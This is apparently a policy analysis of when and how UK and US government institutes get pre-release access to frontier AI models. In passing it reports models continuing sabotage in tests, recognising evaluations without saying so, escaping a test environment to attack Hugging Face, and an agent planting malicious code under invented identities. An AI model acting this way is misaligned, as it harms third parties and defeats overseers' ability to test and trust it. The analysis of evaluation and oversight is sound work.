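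Later results also show why evaluators should repeat early tests. According to Anthropic's card, outside testers had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview attack two simulated computer networks. It completed the attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert over ten hours, but failed against a network that controlled physical equipment. By June, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower", its simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. If this was the same simulation, the model may have succeeded because the testers used a more capable later version or let it work for longer. The early snapshot was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

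UK AISI's next round of tests covered three stages of a single release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, includes the institute's own summaries of the tests. The two products have the same parameters, but Fable 5 adds classifiers and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. UK AISI tested hacking ability on "early checkpoints", looked for misaligned behaviour in "a pre-release checkpoint", and attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

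In the sabotage experiment, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. UK AISI had rerun the tests on the released versions of the three older models, but the Mythos 5 figure came from the pre-release checkpoint and might change if UK AISI repeated the test on the released model. UK AISI had also changed its methods by June, so Mythos Preview's 2% is not directly comparable with its earlier figures of 12% and 7%, and the drop may not reflect steady improvement from an early checkpoint to release.

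The table lists the tests for which a developer or institute described the version.

| System | Tester | Version tested | Access beyond ordinary prompting | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | Several versions of the classifiers | Models with and without safeguards, classifier scores, internal documents | Not given |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then red-teaming of the released product | Not given | Not given |
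| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes | Helpful-only models, monitors' reasoning, selected safeguards off | Two to three months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | An earlier checkpoint and a pre-release snapshot | Full chain of thought | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI (identity partly inferred) | Two successive unreleased checkpoints | Full chain of thought | Not given |
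| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | A pre-release snapshot | Chain of thought | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Early checkpoints and a pre-release checkpoint | Full chain of thought, token probabilities | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI | Final cyber safeguards | Not given | About two days of results by release, with testing still under way |

The institutes have tested many more models than these. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, but it mostly reports aggregate trends and does not compare individual models. UK AISI has since published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. One or both institutes may therefore have seen Google DeepMind's or xAI's models early, even though the table includes neither company.

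### How much time did the testers have?

The table gives only one start date, May 2025, which OpenAI reported for its safeguard work. For the Claude models, words such as "early" and "pre-release" indicate the rough order of the versions, but not how long UK AISI had them. An institute could receive an early checkpoint and still have only a few days to test it.

Short testing periods remained a problem in 2026. Outside testers gave an unpublished machine-learning problem to an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. Researchers had needed five key insights to solve the problem, and the model rediscovered four. Anthropic's card attributes the failure to find the fifth partly to weaknesses in the model's research and partly to lack of time, since experiments are slow to run. It describes the tests of AI research ability as "severely time constrained" and treats the results as a minimum estimate of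 that ability.

UK AISI had similar trouble testing Fable 5's safeguards. It found a partial way around them within a few hours and spent about two more days extending it, but could not reliably get the model to complete long harmful tasks. The institute described these as interim results from "a compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It also had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' strength.

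Part of this delay is hard to avoid because evaluators cannot test the final safeguards until the developer has built them. They can start measuring hacking ability on an early checkpoint, however, so an agreement with a single start date would suit one kind of test better than the other. A developer could instead share the model during post-training, share safeguard prototypes as OpenAI did in 2025, and give evaluators a fixed period at the end to test the launch version.

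Past access also did not guarantee future access. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### What do the British memoranda add?

The British government's memoranda with developers are an obvious place to look for a timetable for access. Technology secretary Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed one on 13 February 2025, according to *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), published by DSIT, the department that contains UK AISI. The memorandum's text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), opens with a section on AI's "transformative potential" and the parties' wish to pursue its most important opportunities.

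Anthropic presented the memorandum as a way to explore how Claude could improve public services, for example by helping people find government information online. An agreement with that purpose is unlikely to set dates for handing over checkpoints.

The government has a similar general memorandum with OpenAI. UK AISI announced a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, which expanded an existing collaboration. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing for dangerous capabilities, testing of safeguards and research on society's resilience to AI. These announcements show that UK AISI works with several developers, but an ongoing relationship does not necessarily set when the institute receives a particular model, so the test reports remain better evidence on timing.

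### Four forms of access

The form and timing of access both affect what an institute can learn. An evaluator might query one version of a model, query a series of checkpoints, hold or inspect the parameters, or see the training data and logs.

Both institutes have queried unreleased models, including o1 in 2024, and developers have sometimes provided more than the models' replies. UK AISI has read chains of thought and used models with their safeguards off. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also provided token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write particular fragments of text next. UK AISI used these to make its simulated workplaces more realistic, so that the model would be less likely to notice it was being tested. The model can stay on the developer's computers for all of these kinds of access.

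UK AISI has also queried more than one checkpoint of Opus 4.5, almost certainly of Mythos Preview, and by its own account of Mythos 5. Querying two or three checkpoints is still far from testing at regular intervals. Anthropic's staff examine multiple snapshots and consider "trends observed during training" when they judge a model's risks. An institute would need a comparable series to check those trends for itself. The best sign that CAISI has had similar access is the September 2025 phrase about "various stages", which doesn't specify any checkpoints.

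With a copy of the parameters, an evaluator could record the network's internal activity, identify patterns associated with particular concepts, and strengthen or suppress those patterns to see how behaviour changes. Anthropic used such methods on Mythos 5 and found that the model could recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI encountered the same problem while testing without access to the model's internal activity. In its tests, Mythos 5 almost never wrote that it might be under evaluation, yet when asked directly it could tell real transcripts from simulated copies 84% of the time. The institute therefore could not be confident that good behaviour in a test would carry over to real use. Access to the internal activity might have helped it find out.

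No published account appears to show either institute holding the parameters of an unreleased model from a leading American developer. Anthropic states on its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, that external evaluations use an API, while the company runs its own evaluations on its own infrastructure. API access protects the parameters from theft, since every additional copy is another target. In October 2026 UK AISI described recent changes to the security of its own evaluations and the work that remained. An institute can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but only after the developer publishes them.

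Training data and logs would show how a model came to behave as it does. They might include the text it learned from, the tasks it attempted during reinforcement learning, the scores it received and any mistakes in the training process. Anthropic's staff used such records to study whether Mythos 5 was thinking about how its work would be graded, and found that it did so more as training went on. The internal documents the company shared with the institutes in 2025 covered safeguards, not training. There seems to be no public example of a government institute receiving a frontier model's training logs.

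A mistake in Anthropic's training shows why these records matter to an outside evaluator. The company generally avoids rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, because a model under such pressure could learn to write reasoning that looks good while hiding its real aims. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally applied some of this pressure to that model and other recent ones. This could make UK AISI's sabotage tests less reliable, because they compare a model's reasoning with its actions. The institute would have needed the training records or a disclosure from Anthropic to learn of the mistake, since it could not have found it simply by questioning the model.

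## What do the US arrangements of 2026 say about unfinished models?

Only one of the two main American documents published in 2026 refers to unfinished models, and neither mentions training records. In May CAISI announced agreements with developers without saying when its access begins. In June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities, and his order lets developers ask about models "under development". Officials have kept the resulting framework secret, but in August they reportedly encouraged companies to send models close to launch.

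### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also announced the renegotiation of older agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST attributed the new terms to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not describe what had changed, and the agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether CAISI now gets models earlier, later or at the same point as before. NIST wrote that the terms were flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Flexible terms could let a developer hand over a checkpoint without a new agreement, but they could also let the developer decide when to hand over every model.

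By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. NIST gave this figure directly after a sentence about testing both before and after release, so it probably includes some tests of models already on the market. Some of the evaluations were of leading models that "remain unreleased".

A model described as "unreleased" may have finished training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still closed to the public on the day of the announcement, although selected partners had been able to use it for four weeks. A developer may also be waiting for a launch date or may have dropped the model. NIST's phrase describes a model's status on 5 May, not how far training had progressed when CAISI tested it. On the invented timeline, an institute that tested the model on day 150 and one that tested it on day 190 could both report on day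 195 that it remained unreleased.

Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is weak evidence of early access, as it was for the models that Anthropic supplied in 2025, but it means that CAISI often tests versions that differ from the product the public will use.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which would change how evaluators get access to a model. Government computers that handle classified material are normally cut off from the public internet, so evaluators there could not query a model over a developer's ordinary API. The developer would have to install the model on an approved system or run it in a secure facility of its own. NIST did not say which it meant, or whether any developer had done either. If CAISI has tested a model in a classified environment, it may have had deeper access than any published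 account describes. But it would also have trouble publishing the results, including which version it tested and when.

### The executive order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security share the task, with the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

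Under clause (a), officials create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level. Because the process is classified, developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

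Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, and its first part covers unfinished models. Developers would be able to ask the government "to determine whether model(s) under development meet the designation". In the invented timeline, the model is plainly under development on day 60 and day 150. The finished model on day 190 arguably is too, if the developer is still working on the filters around it. A developer could therefore ask during training or after it ends.

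The developer starts this process, and the clause provides for an inquiry to the government but not for access to the model. Officials need something to judge, but the order does not specify what. The developer might send its own test results, a description of the training run, or details of an API through which officials could run the secret benchmark. The API would amount to access during training if the developer asked early enough. It may also be the only way to get a reliable answer, since few of a developer's staff are likely to have clearance to run a classified test. This clause is therefore the strongest basis in either text for access during training, though no public account seems to describe a developer using it that way.

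An early answer could also go out of date. In the earlier invented example, a model solved 9% of a set of hacking exercises on day 140 and 41% on day 160. Suppose the NSA had set its threshold at 30% on the same exercises. A developer that asked on day 140 would learn that its model was not covered, but by day 160 that answer would be wrong. The order does not require the developer to ask again.

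Under the second part of clause (b), developers would be able to give the government access to covered frontier models "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" them to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days. The access is also limited to covered models, which excludes a checkpoint that has not yet reached the NSA's threshold, even if the finished model will easily exceed it. The order doesn't specify whether officials would get an API, a helpful-only model or a copy of the parameters.

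The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that news reports have often used as the end point. The Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and the law firm Pillsbury both describe it this way. The difference would have mattered for Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered it to partners on 7 April, so if the order had existed then, the longest possible window would have opened on 8 March. That window may have included some post-training, which probably continued after staff began using the model in late February. Anthropic had not planned a public release, so counting back from one would have given no date.

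Under the third part of clause (b), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define "trusted partner", and it was unclear in August whether a foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If UK AISI did qualify, and lending it a checkpoint counted as a release, a developer that followed the order would show the model to American officials first. If lending a checkpoint does not count as a release, the order does not affect what UK AISI receives.

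Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence for the "development", publication, release or distribution of models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to make a developer get approval before training a model or continuing to train one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reads the clause as confirming that the administration wanted a voluntary approach. The clause limits only section 3, however, and in the same month the government used export controls, a separate power, to restrict two Anthropic models.

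### Thirty days on the invented timeline

How much of the window falls during training depends on how long the developer waits between finishing the model and sharing it. In the invented timeline, post-training ends on day 180 and the public gets the model on day 200. If trusted partners get it on day 190, a full 30 days of access would start on day 160, so officials could watch the last 20 days of post-training and then have ten days with the finished model. If partners have to wait until day 200, the window opens on day 170 and only ten days of it fall during training.

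If the access window opens *W* days before a model's release to partners, and training ends *g* days before that release, officials get *W* − *g* days of access during training, or none if *g* is larger than *W*. A developer that held its finished model for 30 days before sharing it with partners could offer the full window without showing officials an unfinished version.

An earlier draft of the order had different numbers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions a reported 90-day review window. According to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), the New York Times reported that companies could share their models between 14 and 90 days before release. The table applies both ends of that range to the invented timeline, counting back from the release to trusted partners, as the signed order does.

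| Length of window | Partners get the model on day 190 | Partners get the model on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Opens on day 176, with 4 days during training | Opens on day 186, after training |
| 30 days | Opens on day 160, with 20 days during training | Opens on day 170, with 10 days during training |
| 90 days | Opens on day 100, with 80 days during training | Opens on day 110, with 70 days during training |

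A 90-day window would have given officials a different kind of access as well as more time. Pre-training in this example lasts until day 120, so only the 90-day window reaches it, and officials could have followed the model through all of post-training. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removed most of this possibility. But the signed order also dropped the lower figure of 14 days. If the draft meant that participating companies should share a model at least 14 days ahead, it set a minimum that the final order lacks, and testers who keep running out of time might value that guarantee more than the theoretical chance of 90 days.

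Even the full 30 days would probably be too short for UK AISI's longer studies of people using the model, though its automated and manual tests would fit.

### The framework nobody outside may copy

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that officials had finished the voluntary framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) also reported that details of how the government would score models or report the results were not immediately available.

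Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House meeting the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies there. Officials would not let them scan or photograph the document, so even participants have had to rely on memory.

Two press reports suggest that officials did not favour access during training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release "instead of early stage ones". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the same preference for launch-ready models over "early checkpoints" and added that the position had been roughly the same in July. Both reports rely on unnamed sources,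 who may have been describing officials' spoken advice rather than the text of the framework.

There are two sensible reasons for such a preference. The o1 tests showed that an unfinished model can fail for trivial reasons, and a review meant to decide who may safely receive a model should test something close to what they will receive. But the results then come too late to influence training. The preference is also hard to reconcile with the 30-day window. On the invented timeline, a developer that waited for a finished model on day 180 and then gave officials the full 30 days could not share it with partners until day 210, ten days after the planned public launch. It would have to delay the launch, shorten the review or send a near-final model.

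Another reported term fits finished models better. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the term to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using the model, or use it less, while the government examined it. If so, a developer could hardly continue post-training during the review, because its engineers need constant access to the model for that work. The restriction could still reduce the risks of internal use. In the invented timeline, staff begin using the model on day 160, the same day a full window would open if partners got the model on day 190.

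The framework reportedly defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. This seems broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, but also narrower, because it leaves out open-weight models. Officials told companies that they might add such models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, and some people familiar with the meeting said the framework would change with the technology. For now, developers do not seem to be invited to share open-weight models at any stage before release. Testing these models beforehand would be especially useful because, unlike closed models, developers cannot withdraw them once the parameters are published.

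A month later, companies still did not know how to approach the government under the framework, who would review their models, or exactly which models it covered. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that officials had in effect told companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. This vagueness matters most for a model in training, because even its developer is uncertain of its final abilities. The same article reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents a model causes before release. A serious incident of this kind had occurred in July, when OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days.

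### Has the text come out since?

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That week, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release, Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers and that Congress should be involved.

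By 15 September, the government had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in the lawsuit described in the nonprofit's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). But Marcus (2026) qualified the headline of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with "Very partly" and wrote that almost nobody knew what was in the framework.

On the same day, the nonprofit narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework itself and documents naming the trusted partners. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on 30 October on behalf of four of the bodies involved. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration withheld the records despite a September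 agreement with the nonprofit.

The refusal still produced some information, because the government had to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026, and a draft of the executive order from 24 May. The seven-page document is long enough to include a timetable, but the reported description doesn't show whether it does.

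The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework are odd given what officials had said before. It cited three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act: Exemption 1, for classified information, Exemption 3, for information that another law protects, and Exemption 5, mainly for internal and privileged government documents. But in August a White House official had defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Either the framework contained classified parts all along or officials classified some of it later. Exemption 5 may also be hard to defend, since officials had already shown the document to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, filed a separate request and told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind were "textbook public records". A court may yet agree,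 but neither the text of the framework nor an official account of when access should begin appears to have come out since.

### CAISI, the NSA and the White House

A developer that wants to show the government an unfinished model now has two possible routes. It can use its agreement with CAISI, which in May was still the industry's main point of contact for testing. Or it can use the framework, in which the NSA's director decides which models are covered and officials from several agencies review them. Section 3 of the order does not change CAISI's agreements, so the 30-day limit does not prevent a developer from giving CAISI a checkpoint months before launch.

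CAISI's place in the framework is less clear. The order has officials consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, while they design the system. But it doesn't list either of them among the people the NSA's director should consult when deciding whether a model is covered. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Reuters nevertheless wrote in October that CAISI played a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

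This division makes it harder for the public to find out when access begins. The NSA would judge a half-trained model using a classified test and threshold, and the order does not require anyone to announce the decision. If a developer said it had worked with the government before release, the public still would not know which route it had taken.

CAISI itself has become a poorer source of information. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

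Such reports had been among the few official sources on which version of a model a tester received. The institutes' joint report on o1, for instance, was more specific about the version than OpenAI's account of their tests. With no new American reports, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish and on UK AISI, whose access varies by developer. The pause lasted well beyond August, when officials finished the framework and members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

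White House officials had meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around April, before or close to the announcement of the new agreements. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

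Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The story includes no examples, and other people quoted in it argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Cairncross's office withheld all 60 pages in October, so outsiders have little reason to expect it to be more open about when the centre receives a model. They could still separately request records that stay at the Commerce Department.

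Developers could publish the dates themselves, unless the framework's nondisclosure terms prevent it. According to Forlini, Google disclosed in July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, but the reported statement doesn't include when access began or how far training had progressed.

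## What happened when access was withheld or restricted?

UK AISI has several times not received the pre-release access it expected, and no developer appears to have been penalized. The US government was more successful in June 2026, when it cut off access to two Anthropic models by legal order and OpenAI restricted one of its own models at the government's request. All of these cases involved models at or near release, so they are only indirect evidence about access during training.

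### Late access in 2024 and 2025

Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four leading developers had not yet provided models for the testing expected after the Bletchley summit. None had clearly broken a commitment, because no signed text set a date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly supplied models by June, and OpenAI did so before it released o1 in December. The developers did roughly what the government expected, months late and without legal pressure.

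The next dispute was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, mainly because it had published no safety report alongside the model. The company replied that it was honouring the commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

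Google's two statements about testing are compatible, since an institute can test a model after release. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for giving a government access, so sharing a model late did not by itself clearly breach them. The lawmakers had a stronger argument about publication, because the companies had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. The dispute does not seem to have damaged relations with UK AISI, which announced a broader research agreement with Google DeepMind that December.

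### Claude Mythos 5.1

The 2026 case was more serious because UK AISI lost access it had previously had. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to the public. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

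No known document required Anthropic to supply the model. The British expectation that it would was based on past practice, mainly the close cooperation Anthropic described in 2025 and UK AISI's testing of early Mythos 5 checkpoints before that model's launch in June.

Anthropic did have a version ready for outsiders. METR (2026) had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. If that period ended before the launch, it began no later than about 18 August. METR also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. But its work could not replace the British tests. METR made a preliminary assessment of how well the model does AI research, based mainly on what Anthropic told it, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

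Anthropic does not seem to have publicly explained its decision. One possible reason is that UK AISI had just had trouble with the previous model. According to Ticong, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment.

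That pause could explain why UK AISI ran no hacking tests on Mythos 5.1. But it is a poor explanation for the loss of all the other tests, because the institute's sabotage tests take place in simulated workplaces and mostly involve reading what the model writes.

The other likely reason is pressure from Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned coordinating with the US government to widen access. Ticong pointed out that this cannot be the full explanation, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, and UK AISI had still been able to test it. US policy may have changed in the meantime, or UK AISI may already have had Mythos 5 when the restrictions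 began.

Some British officials privately voiced concern to the Financial Times about what they saw as a wider protectionist shift among US companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the week before, ahead of its public release. The two US companies had therefore treated the institute differently at almost the same time, although neither had broken a rule.

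UK AISI could presumably still have used Fable 5.1 as a customer after 1 September, but that would not have replaced the access it lost, because the product's safeguards block many of the hacking and biology requests the institute most needs to try.

### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to restrict a model in June.

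The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and added that the developers were American companies as a further reason for it. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. If the official was right, the policy existed before the news report and may have covered Mythos 5.1 from the start. GPT-6 Astra would also be consistent with the policy if American officials had finished with it before UK AISI began, but nobody has published the dates.

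It is less clear which other models UK AISI missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But the reporting behind the article describes a request and does not establish that Anthropic refused the institute again. Stan wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House so far, giving Mythos 5.1 as the example.

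A request to wait can use up the time available for British testing without forbidding it. In the hypothetical timeline, post-training runs until day 180 and the model is released to the public on day 200. If UK AISI can start only after the US review ends, its access depends on when that review begins and how long it takes.

| US review begins | Length of US review | UK AISI could start | UK testing time before public release |
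|---|---|---|---|
| Day 150 | 14 days | Day 164 | 36 days, of which 16 are during training |
| Day 160 | 30 days | Day 190 | 10 days, all after training |
| Day 180 | 14 days | Day 194 | 6 days, all after training |
| Day 180 | 30 days | Day 210 | None, unless the developer delays the launch |

American officials had reportedly told companies in August that they preferred launch-ready models to early ones, which is consistent with the reviews that begin on day 180. If they also expected UK AISI to wait for its checkpoints, the institute would have lost all access during training, even from a developer willing to provide it. The reports refer only to "new models", so the White House may not have considered checkpoints.

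### The reversal, and what UK AISI has received since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, American developers could now give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither the text of the original request nor any written withdrawal seems to be public, so the evidence for both comes from unnamed officials and newspaper reports.

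*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the actual interruption may have been longer. Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days when the Telegraph published its story. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective, but they conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. Only legislation would give it a right to that access.

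Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had already asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering "additional statutory requirements" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had prompted her question, and she did not mention Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

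Since the reversal, the best evidence of British access concerns OpenAI. On 1 December, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI is therefore still giving the institute versions that the public cannot use. But the results do not show whether the institute received that version of GPT-6.2 Astra before or after the model's launch.

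Those results include no recent Anthropic model, which may reflect a lack of access, Anthropic's earlier pause on some outside cyber tests, or just the order in which UK AISI tested models. The institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' frontier models "in the future".

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes. UK AISI might qualify, but this would give it access only to a released product. No public account seems to establish whether UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before the launch, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. The reversal removed an American objection but did not oblige Anthropic to resume sharing.

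### An order and a request in June 2026

American officials had already shown in June that a government can do much more when it has legal power over a developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the launch of both models on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them.

The department was using export controls, which let it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so the ban covered foreign employees of American companies as well as users abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, within hours by one account and a day later by another.

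A 3 August letter signed by five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes what followed. The department had cited a national security concern without disclosing it, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June Anthropic was able to restore Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that all the trusted partners were American, and that the European Union lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it.

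UK AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic launched the product on 9 June. On its face, the directive would have stopped that work three days later unless the institute had an exemption. Neither side appears to have said whether it had one.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, published on 25 June. OpenAI agreed and began the limited release the next day. Altman told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

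A company that defies an export control risks penalties, whereas OpenAI could have refused the request without breaking any law. It is harder to judge how free OpenAI felt to refuse, because Anthropic's models had gone offline less than two weeks earlier. Axios' source denied that the administration was taking a tougher approach, and said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive. The senators nevertheless asked what legal authority the administration relies on when it seeks changes to a model, including when it raises "the prospect of an export control" if the company does not comply.

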